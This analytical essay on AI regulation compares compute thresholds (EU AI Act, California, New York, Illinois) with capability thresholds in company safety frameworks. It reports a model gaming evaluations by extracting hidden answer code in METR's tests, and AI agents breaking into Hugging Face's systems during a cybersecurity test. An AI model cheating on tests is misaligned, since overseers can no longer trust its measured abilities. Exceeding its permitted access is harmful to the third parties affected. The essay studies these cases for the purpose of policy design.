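Companies may respond to a threshold by staying just under it, and economists call the resulting cluster bunching. In France, a firm with 50 or more employees must create a works council, set up a health and safety committee and report detailed information on its staff to the labour ministry, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2012, revised 2016) shows that far fewer French manufacturers had exactly 50 employees than had 49. American firms showed no such bunching just below 50.

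To measure bunching, researchers estimate how many firms of each size there would have been without the law. They can do this because firm sizes usually follow a power law, in which the number of firms falls predictably as size increases. For example, if the number of firms is proportional to 1/n², where n is the number of employees, and 1,000 firms have 10 employees, then about 42 should have 49 and 40 should have 50. If researchers instead count 90 firms with 49 employees and 15 with 50, there are 48 more firms than expected at 49 and 25 fewer at 50. In real data, the excess spreads over sizes slightly below 49, partly because firms and statisticians count employees imperfectly, and some firms still have 50 employees or slightly more, perhaps because they can't change size quickly.

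Garicano and colleagues also find that above the gap, the number of firms again falls with size along a power law, but a lower one than for smaller firms. This is because the duties make each worker more expensive, so the firms employ fewer people. From the size of this downward shift and the shape of the bulge, they estimate that the duties cost firms the same as a 2.3 percent tax on labour.

Even a small cost can cause a lot of bunching. In an example by Garicano and colleagues, crossing the line adds 1 percent to a firm's whole wage bill, plus a fixed cost of 7 percent of one worker's wage, and this leaves no firms between 49 and about 60 employees. In the example, a firm whose best size without the law would be 55 loses about 17 percent of one worker's wage by stopping at 49, because a firm near its best size loses very little profit by being slightly smaller. Growing past the line would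 cost it about 61 percent. If the law instead charged 1 percent only on workers beyond the 49th, with no fixed cost, the gap in firm sizes would almost disappear. A legislature could therefore reduce bunching by phasing duties in as firms grow, although some duties, such as setting up a works council, seem hard to phase in.

The total cost to the economy can be much larger than the cost to any one firm. Garicano and colleagues estimate it at 3.4 percent of GDP when French wages adjust as slowly as they do, and 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. Productive firms stay too small, and some people lose their jobs. Workers lose the most, while small firms gain because they pay lower wages and escape the duties. These figures depend heavily on the model, which leaves out anything workers gain from the duties, such as the benefits of a safety committee.

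Bunching just below a threshold can mean that the rule is working. If most drivers on a road with a 65 limit do 64, the limit is working, because speed is dangerous. But a firm with 49 employees isn't obviously safer to work in than one with 51, so bunching there mostly means that fewer workers have the law's protection. Whether bunching below a limit on training compute is a problem depends on how closely compute tracks what a model can do.

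The numbers may also be false, as many of the auditors' dust readings in Gujarat were. If several AI developers reported totals slightly below a threshold, the regulator would need its own measurements to tell whether they had trained smaller models or counted differently.

### How much carries over to a handful of AI companies

Researchers could not repeat most of these studies on the few companies that build frontier models. Suppose a regulator used a lottery to assign auditors to three of six developers and let the other three choose their own. There are 20 ways to pick three companies out of six, so even if each company with an assigned auditor reported more problems than any of the other three, a result that extreme would occur by chance one time in 20. Bunching is even harder to measure, because six companies are too few to form the smooth curve needed to estimate what is missing.

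The older findings also come from companies much weaker than AI developers. The Gujarat plants each had less than about two million dollars of capital, and the regulator had cut off power or water to about a tenth of them in the year before the trial. A heavily polluting plant therefore had a lot to lose from an accurate reading. If a government would never take a popular AI model off the market, more honest audits would probably change the company's behaviour much less.

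Checking the auditors of AI models would also be harder. The engineers in Gujarat sampled the same pollutants as the auditors, at the same places and with the same equipment, so a large and repeated difference pointed to a false report. But two honest teams can get different results from the same AI model if one writes better prompts. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms, and an auditor could learn what she needed about a textile plant in a day. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor needs time to understand a complicated client. Longer assignments would also give the auditor more time to adopt the client's outlook.

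The main audit result seems more likely to hold for AI in direction than in size. Gujarat's auditors were technically qualified, could lose their licences and worked under a regulator willing to punish polluters, yet they still reported what their clients wanted. An AI auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has much the same incentive, and a developer can afford to pay far more for a favourable report.

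A public evaluator could gather better evidence by choosing at random which tests to repeat, instead of which companies to check. If six developers each reported 40 test results a year, the evaluator could repeat eight tests from each, for 48 comparisons in all. A company's eight comparisons would give a rough idea of how far to trust its reports. The comparisons would be much weaker evidence of whether the checks made the industry more honest, because all six companies would know that the evaluator might repeat any of their tests.

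## Thresholds based on training compute and company size

French law uses a firm's number of employees to determine which duties it owes. Thresholds in frontier AI laws are mostly based on the number of operations used to train a model, and three American states also use the developer's revenue. Neither quantity measures danger, but legislators use them because a developer can state both before anyone has tested the model.

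### The legal texts and their status

The EU AI Act sets the lowest threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Providers of such models have extra duties, including assessing and reducing the risk and reporting serious incidents (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

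Under Articles 51 and 52 of the Act, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and it may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can reject that argument. It can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as test results and the number of business users, and the developer can request a reassessment six months later. The 10^25 threshold therefore mainly determines the burden of proof, since the developer must show that a model above it doesn't need the extra duties, while the Commission must show that a model below it does.

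The American figure is ten times higher. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept the 10^26 threshold. *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a note by the law firm McDermott, traces the Illinois threshold to the order.

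California's SB 1047, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, added a second condition. The computing had to cost more than 100 million dollars at market prices "as reasonably assessed by the developer". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the 10^26 threshold but replaces the cost condition with a revenue test. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, developers above the compute threshold must publish a short report on each model, and those that also have annual revenue above 500 million dollars must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks as well.

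New York and Illinois then adopted the same two figures, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

| Law | Training compute | Money test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | In force, with duties for these models since August 2025 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
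| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Same as SB 53 | Signed, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Same as SB 53 | Signed, takes effect on 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that a presidential order of 11 December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order alone cannot repeal a state law, so the thresholds in state laws stand unless a court or Congress removes them.

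### Counting the operations in one model

A rough count of training operations needs only the number of parameters in the model and the number of tokens in the training data. Parameters are the individual numbers that make up a model's weights, and tokens are fragments of text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The total is about 6 × parameters × tokens.

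For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, this gives

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

The model's training compute is well above the European threshold but little more than a third of the American one. Its developer would have to notify the Commission, but would have no obligations under the three state laws if it had trained no larger model.

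### The same model after distillation, fine-tuning and heavy use

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, so that the small model picks up much of the large one's ability. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates 5 trillion tokens of text, and the developer trains a 70-billion-parameter model on them. Training the small model takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12) = 2.1 × 10^24 operations. Generating the text takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 4 × 10^24 in total.

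The preamble to the EU AI Act counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data, which brings the small model's total to 6.1 × 10^24 operations, still below the threshold of 10^25. The preamble doesn't mention the 3.6 × 10^25 operations used to train the large model, and including those would have put the small model above the threshold. The American laws don't cover the small model under any method of counting.

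New York's legislature tried to close this gap. The bill it first passed, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's training cost more than 5 million dollars. The clause would have applied only where the large model itself passed 10^26 operations and 100 million dollars, as a version with 2 trillion parameters probably would. Whether it applied would also have depended on the price of computing. If a rented chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs 2 dollars an hour, training the 70-billion-parameter model costs about 2.9 million dollars, which is below the threshold. The clause would apply at 4 dollars an hour, because training would then cost 5.8 million. The developer would have assessed the price itself, subject to a duty to be reasonable.

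The bill also defined distillation as producing a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities", which put an open-ended standard inside a numerical rule. A developer could have argued that its small model was noticeably worse and so fell outside the definition. The final text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no distillation clause. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* links the weaker final text to pressure from the technology industry.

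Later training is easier to count, but the laws differ on whose training it counts as. Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model spends another 7 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning. New York and Illinois add later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run, which brings the total to 1.06 × 10^26 operations and makes the model a frontier model.

The result may differ if a second, unrelated company does the reinforcement learning. New York defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. The first company used 3.6 × 10^25 operations and the second 7 × 10^25, so on a natural reading neither is a frontier developer, even though the finished model is a frontier model. The definition of "person" includes a group "acting in concert", which should stop a company from avoiding the rule by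 splitting a run with a partner. It wouldn't cover two companies that had never spoken, even if one downloaded the other's weights. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* words its definition a little differently, and a court there might hold the second company responsible.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 operations, and the second company is far above that. A company that used 1.1 × 10^25 would stay below a third, although training its own model with that much compute would cross the Act's threshold. The limit also rises with the original model's training compute, so a company modifying a model trained with 6 × 10^26 operations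 can use almost 2 × 10^26 before becoming the provider of a new one. For fine-tuned versions of models it already covered, SB 1047 would instead have set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than 10 million dollars.

None of these laws counts the computation done when someone uses a model. The 400-billion-parameter model needs about 8 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. If a user lets it reason for 100,000 tokens in each of a hundred separate attempts, the answer takes 10,000 times as much computation and will be better on many problems, but the total counted under the laws stays at 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

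Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, considers this the clearest loophole in the existing thresholds, and suggests that a model trained with 10^24 operations might match one trained with 10^26 if it used enough computation on each answer. The hundredfold difference is illustrative, not measured. The thresholds do capture some of the effect, because developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length, and that training counts toward the total.

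### Revenue as a measure of size

The revenue test in the three states has a different purpose: to keep the more expensive duties off companies that might struggle to pay for them. Revenue is also hard to misstate for long, because auditors, investors and tax authorities already check it. New York and Illinois combine the revenue of a developer and its affiliates (companies under common control), so a technology group can't avoid the duties by putting its AI laboratory into a small subsidiary. They don't count the revenue of a large investor that doesn't control the developer.

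The test misses a company that has raised a lot of money but sold little. Suppose a laboratory has spent 400 million dollars of its investors' money training frontier models and has revenue of 50 million. It would have been a "large developer" under New York's 2025 bill, which used that term for companies that had spent more than 100 million dollars on such training. Under the final act it would be an ordinary frontier developer, which doesn't have to publish a framework. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the switch from spending to revenue as a narrowing of the law.

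The revenue threshold matters more than the two-tier design suggests, because the main civil penalties in the New York and Illinois acts apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must still report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each model, but one that earns 50 million dollars could fail to report an incident without facing those penalties. It also stays in the lower tier until the calendar year after its revenue passes 500 million dollars, which is a long time for a company that is growing quickly.

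California's legislators acknowledged in the findings of *California SB 53* (Emerging Technology Observatory, 2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose "significant catastrophic risk" and need further legislation. A test based on spending would address that concern better than one based on revenue, because a developer has to spend the money before it has a dangerous model and may earn revenue only afterwards. However, spending on training is harder for outsiders to check than revenue.

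### How closely compute tracks ability

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the main case for compute thresholds in a 2024 paper. They argued that training compute tends to rise with a model's abilities, that a developer can estimate it before training starts, and that a regulator can calculate it without testing the model. They proposed using compute only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Tests of those models would then determine which safeguards they needed.

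Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, similarly favors compute thresholds over regulating dangerous abilities directly. Direct regulation would be simpler in principle, but developers often discover what a model can do only after training or even releasing it, and by then somebody may have misused or stolen it. A compute threshold also spares most of the industry, because only a few companies can afford such large training runs. Belfield assumes that progress will keep depending on more computing power, and concedes that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms could replace that extra power.

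Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, challenged this assumption the same year. In Ansari's summary, she called compute thresholds shortsighted because the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and because the thresholds don't account for how people use a model after training. In his veto message for SB 1047, Newsom similarly warned that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a law with the same compute threshold but much lighter duties.

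Measurements support parts of both positions. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. At that rate, an ability that first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations could be reached with 10^25 about 27 months later, or between 17 and 47 months later across the plausible range. The estimate covers models from 2012 to 2023 and measures how well they predict text, so it may not hold for the skills that worry governments most, such as planning a laboratory procedure.

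In September 2025 Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about five months before GPT-5. GPT-5 was still more capable, because OpenAI had put more of its effort into post-training, which at the time produced larger gains for the same compute. A threshold between the two totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5. However, OpenAI has not published either total, and Epoch expected the company's next generation to use more compute again.

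This reversal is a bigger problem for a bright line than for a rough filter. Belfield puts GPT-4's training compute at 2 × 10^25 operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-2's, and GPT-4 is clearly much more capable. Compute is a good guide to which models are more capable when their totals differ a thousandfold, but a poor one when they differ by a factor of two or three. A company that wants to avoid a threshold will usually be working within that smaller range, so a cluster of models just below the line, like the French firms with 49 employees, could include some of the most capable ones.

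The number of models above each threshold has grown quickly. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 above 10^25 by June 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for SB 1047, stated in its *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (August 2024) that no available model reached the bill's threshold. By the time Illinois passed its law in 2026, a handful of models exceeded 10^26, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

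A fixed threshold therefore covers more models each year, many of them no longer near the frontier, while smaller models below it gain abilities once found only in models above it. Raising the threshold reduces over-inclusion but worsens under-inclusion, and lowering it does the reverse. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues, who defend the European approach, recommend raising its threshold to 10^26 with regular reviews. The example model would then no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk, and the Commission would have to designate it individually.

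Such errors matter less under the European law than under the American ones, because the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. In New York or Illinois, a developer whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train has no duties under the act, however dangerous officials think the model is. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem because its ban applies to any amount.

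### Who can change the number

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, advises lawmakers to provide ways of changing both a threshold's value and what it measures. The EU comes closest to this, because Article 51(3) of its AI Act lets the Commission amend the number and add other indicators as technology develops, though Ansari notes that the article contains no formula for doing so.

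SB 1047 would have given a state agency a narrower power. From 2027, the agency could have changed the compute figure but not the 100-million-dollar condition, as Inside Global Tech explains. That restriction would have mattered as computing became cheaper. At the prices in the distillation example, 10^26 operations cost about 139 million dollars. If the price halved, they would cost 69 million, and a model would need 1.44 × 10^26 operations to reach 100 million dollars. The agency could not have brought models that cost less than that back under the bill by lowering the compute figure.

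The laws that passed leave the decision to legislators. A California state department may advise the Legislature on redefining which companies the law covers. The New York office that administers the RAISE Act can recommend changes in annual reports from 2028, and the Illinois agency can do the same from 2029. New York's office may also write rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting requirements, but the act gives it no express power to change the definitions.

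Leaving the threshold to a legislature makes it harder to change quietly, but also slows necessary changes. Legislators used the same figure from the executive order of October 2023 to the Illinois law of July 2026. Over that period, frontier training runs grew about 45-fold if they kept doubling every six months, the long-run trend that Ansari reports.

Requests to raise the threshold will probably be easier to support than requests to lower it, whoever has the power to change it. A company that wants a higher threshold can count the models above the current one and point to the paperwork. Anyone who wants a lower threshold has to show that a smaller model is dangerous, and companies hold most of the test results that would show this. A regulator that could run its own tests on models below the threshold would correct some of this imbalance.

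### Disputes that a number ends, and disputes that it moves

A developer that has used 5 × 10^26 operations to train a model exceeds both thresholds under any plausible counting method. Officials don't have to decide whether the model is "advanced" or investigate why the company built it, as they had to investigate traders' motives under the Volcker Rule. In such clear cases, a numerical threshold leaves the company very little to dispute, as its supporters promise.

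When a training run is close to a threshold, the argument is about how to count its compute. An outsider can estimate the total from the number of chips, their top speed, the length of the run and the share of that speed they achieved. Suppose a company ran 30,000 chips for 100 days, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second. If the chips achieved 40 percent of that speed, the total is 1.04 × 10^26 operations, which is above the American threshold, but at 38 percent it is 9.8 × 10^25, which is below. Few people outside the company could tell those two cases apart. The Commission's guidelines accept estimates with an error of up to 30 percent, which is realistic but gives a developer near the threshold some freedom to choose which side its model falls on.

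New York's definition includes a developer that "intends to use" enough computing power to exceed the threshold, so the law can apply before a training run is finished. But a company whose run stands at 9 × 10^25 operations can say it always planned to stop there.

Both the European and the American thresholds also rely on what companies report. Ansari finds that no jurisdiction has an independent technical way to verify a compute total or to confirm that a developer has disclosed every relevant training run. Cloud companies' billing records could supply part of the evidence now, but they leave out training that a developer does on its own computers or splits across several providers. Electricity use can reveal a very large computing job, but not whether the job was AI training. Chips with tamper-resistant counters would be more precise, but according to one estimate Ansari cites, they would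 take 18 months to four years to develop, and it would take another four years before enough of them were in use.

These methods could expose a company that reported a tenth of its real total, but not one that understated it by 5 percent. That margin of error might be acceptable if officials received the figures. The New York and Illinois acts require developers to publish details such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute. A developer that calculates a total just below 10^26 can conclude that the law doesn't apply and send officials nothing.

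Legislators could fix this without changing who bears the main duties. Under the chemical weapons treaty, plants that make Schedule 2 chemicals must declare their production at a tenth of the amount that triggers inspections. A similar rule for AI would make developers report their compute totals and counting methods once they reach 10^25 operations, while the safety duties would still begin at 10^26. Officials would then know about the 400-billion-parameter model, and could ask why several companies had all stopped at 9.8 × 10^25.

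## Thresholds based on what a model can do

A capability threshold imposes a duty once tests show that a model has a particular dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone shut down a power station. This addresses the danger directly, whereas officials cannot tell from a training total of 9.8 × 10^25 operations whether a model has that ability. The most detailed examples are in the safety policies that AI companies write for themselves, where the company that has to obey the threshold also controls every part of it.

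### From a harm to a duty

A drafter builds a capability threshold by naming a harm, describing an ability that would make it much more likely, choosing a test, setting a passing score and attaching a duty. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the safety policy of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, covers only harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It applies to three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two levels, High and Critical. A High model makes existing dangers significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A Critical model creates a new kind of danger and needs safeguards during development too.

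| Step | OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Catastrophic attacks, for example on military or industrial systems | OpenAI staff, with approval from its Safety Advisory Group |
| Ability | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carrying out new kinds of attack from a general instruction | The same |
| Test | Automated tests, then trials by experts if the group wants them | OpenAI staff and the group |
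| Passing score | Scores set in advance, followed by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence | The group recommends, the chief executive decides |
| Duty | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards | The chief executive, whom the board can overrule |

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can decide without it. Outside testers take part when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. Even the factories in Gujarat, which chose their own auditors, had less control than OpenAI has, because the law set their dust limit at 150 milligrams. California now requires large developers to publish a framework but lets them choose their own thresholds.

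A company can narrow such a policy before any testing begins, when it chooses which harms to track. OpenAI tracks a harm only if it is plausible, severe, measurable, not possible with the tools available in about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The blogger thezvi objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that this excludes every danger that nobody has yet named or learned to measure. In the 2025 revision, OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, saying that its risks did not fit the definition of severe harm.

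How a threshold describes the ability matters just as much. In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year keeps the threshold from gradually loosening. Suppose novices complete a difficult laboratory task 5 percent of the time with 2021 tools, and each year's new model adds 5 percentage points. After six years they succeed 35 percent of the time. If each model were compared only with the previous year's, the developer could truthfully report every year that its model added very little.

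### The case for measuring ability

The best argument for capability thresholds, despite the work they require, is that only a model's abilities track the danger it poses. A criminal attacking a hospital's network needs a model that can break in, however many operations went into training it. A capability threshold would cover a small distilled model that fell below every compute threshold, if that model could do the dangerous thing, and would spare a huge model that couldn't. It also wouldn't need raising each time computing became cheaper. Compute can still serve as a first filter.

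This argument is right about the ideal measurement, but a regulator has to work with test scores, which are only a proxy for the danger. They are a closer proxy than compute, especially when the test is to break into a real browser. Testing takes more skill than measuring compute, though, and a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

### How companies have revised their own thresholds

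Before April 2025, OpenAI had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). The revised framework has no medium level, and it lets OpenAI release a High model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The change was probably smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI already repeated its tests with the safeguards switched on, so a model with dangerous abilities could pass if the safeguards held. But the old rule gave outsiders a stated level to check, while the new one lets OpenAI judge for itself whether it has met the open-ended standard of "sufficiently".

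Fortune also reported a new provision for "critical risk" models when a rival has already released a similar one. The clause is narrower than that suggests, because OpenAI may lower its safeguards only if it confirms that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection, judges that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, announces the change publicly, and stays more protective than the rival. The last condition is weak. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95 percent of dangerous requests and the rival's stopped 40 percent, OpenAI could drop to 50 percent and still meet it.

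Anthropic has separate thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and for novel ones (CB-2). In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Both statements can be true, because a model might help a skilled team a great deal without enabling a new kind of weapon. But Anthropic decides where one ends and the other begins, and an outsider would have trouble checking that decision.

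A company can also keep its thresholds but weaken the duty attached to them. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had rewritten its policy to remove a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report citing the news site TechCrunch, says Anthropic later delayed the pretraining of new models by six weeks and described the decision as unconnected to any safety incident. The company was still willing to slow down, but it had removed a rule that could have required it to.

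Competition explains these changes at least as well as bad faith does. A developer that pauses alone loses customers to one that doesn't, so even a sincere company has a reason to loosen its own rule. A legal threshold would apply to every developer, but they would then share a reason to ask the legislature to loosen it.

### How OpenAI came to classify Astra as Critical

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the precautions that followed, including isolated test environments and a pause in any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra with software tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical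 capabilities* (2026) says its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It is hard to know how much the threshold contributed to this, because the company might have paused without one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links the two-week pause to an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

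On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical level. The model had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known software flaws. It had also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system, and combined them into working attacks. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its own safeguards sufficient for release. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra and let only selected users access the most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as Critical.

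OpenAI deserves credit for giving its own product its most serious rating, at some commercial cost. The threshold had some effect in a case where the evidence was overwhelming. It was much less clear what OpenAI had to do once a model reached that level. The 2025 framework required it to halt development at Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, had complained that the company hadn't yet worked out how it would respond to that level. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, when Astra may have reached it, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI therefore decided what a Critical model required while it was preparing one for sale. A legislature that wants to avoid this has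 to specify what developers must do at a threshold when it sets the threshold.

### One model, three task lengths

Astra was far above the threshold on most of the evidence. Disputes are more likely over a model near the threshold, and two measurements from 2026 show how much room for argument there can be.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon". It sets the model software tasks, records how long skilled people need for each, and calculates the length of task the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. For example, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

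| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

If a law required special safeguards for any model with a horizon above 24 hours, OpenAI would cite the 11.3 hours given by METR's usual method. A regulator would reply that a model able to find hidden code is more capable, and cite 270 hours. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

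The side that did not have to prove its case would probably win. If the regulator had to show that the model was over 24 hours, it would fail under the usual method and also with the cheating left out, where the interval starts at 13 hours. It could succeed only with a figure from outside the test's reliable range. If OpenAI had to show that the model was under 24 hours, it would also fail, because even the most favourable interval runs up to 40 hours.

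A better-drafted law could settle part of this in advance by matching the scoring to the harm. A stolen answer shouldn't count if legislators are worried about AI replacing research engineers, because it doesn't advance the research, whereas for cyberattacks, stealing the answer is very close to the ability they fear. But METR warns that a task's wording and the instructions around it can affect how often a model cheats, so the parties could still argue about who wrote them.

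METR also concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol didn't meet OpenAI's Critical level for AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. That conclusion may well be correct, but when an independent test fails, the outside tester can end up relying on the company's evidence.

### One model, two scores on the same games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a player must work out without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, connects each model to the games through a "harness", software that passes information between them. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. The score also depended heavily on how much reasoning testers allowed. With the standard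 harness, it rose from 17.5 percent at the low setting to 62.7 percent at the highest.

OpenAI had challenged the standard harness in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest part of a long history, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. The company recommended testing models with the settings its customers use.

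Suppose a law set a limit of 80 percent on a puzzle test like this one, though nobody proposes to regulate AI that way. OpenAI would then have a reason to defend the standard harness it had criticised. It could argue that this harness treats all developers alike, which is why ARC Prize uses it to compare them. The regulator could cite OpenAI's own article in reply, and add that OpenAI advertised the 99.9 percent score when it launched the model. The regulator should win, since a safety test is meant to find the most that a model can do, and OpenAI promises in its framework to test with the best set-up available. But if the legislature had written the standard harness into the law, OpenAI would win, because the model's score with that harness, 62.7 percent, is below the limit.

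So far, developers have mostly had reason to dispute scores that seemed too low, because high scores help sell models. A legal limit would give them reason to dispute scores that seemed too high instead. Journalists also make mistakes with these scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own launch coverage put Astra's 99.9 percent beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, though the scores came from different harnesses. A minister relying on the press could easily misjudge how fast models were improving.

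### When the test itself is wrong

Testers can agree on the set-up and still get a wrong answer because the test contains errors. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems. The Decoder reported that OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, about 28 percent of the set, and found that at least 59.4 percent of those had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

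That comes to 82 faulty problems out of 500. If the checks on those problems rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score just under 84 percent. A legal limit of 85 percent would then never apply to a model that solved the problems without memorised answers, however capable, but could apply to a weaker model that had memorised the expected answers.

OpenAI also worried about memorisation after Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, because the model might have seen the material before. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. The new result makes the old one more believable, but a test of 20 problems can't measure a model's ability precisely.

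Companies are well placed to find errors like these, because they run the tests constantly and have the engineers to check them. But if a high score triggered legal duties, a developer would have reason to report the checks that wrongly accepted its model's answers and keep quiet about those that wrongly rejected them. A regulator therefore needs its own staff to audit tests for both kinds of error.

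### Fixing the test in advance

Legislators could end many of these disputes by having a regulator publish a full test protocol, including the harness, the amount of reasoning, the treatment of cheating and the number of attempts. The number of attempts is easy to overlook. Suppose a model solves half of all problems of a certain kind, and the limit is 14 correct answers on a test of 20 such problems. In a single run, the model reaches the limit by luck about 6 percent of the time. If the regulator may run the test ten times and keep the best result, the chance rises to about 45 percent. Similarly, a developer that may pick its worst run is more likely to get a result below the limit.

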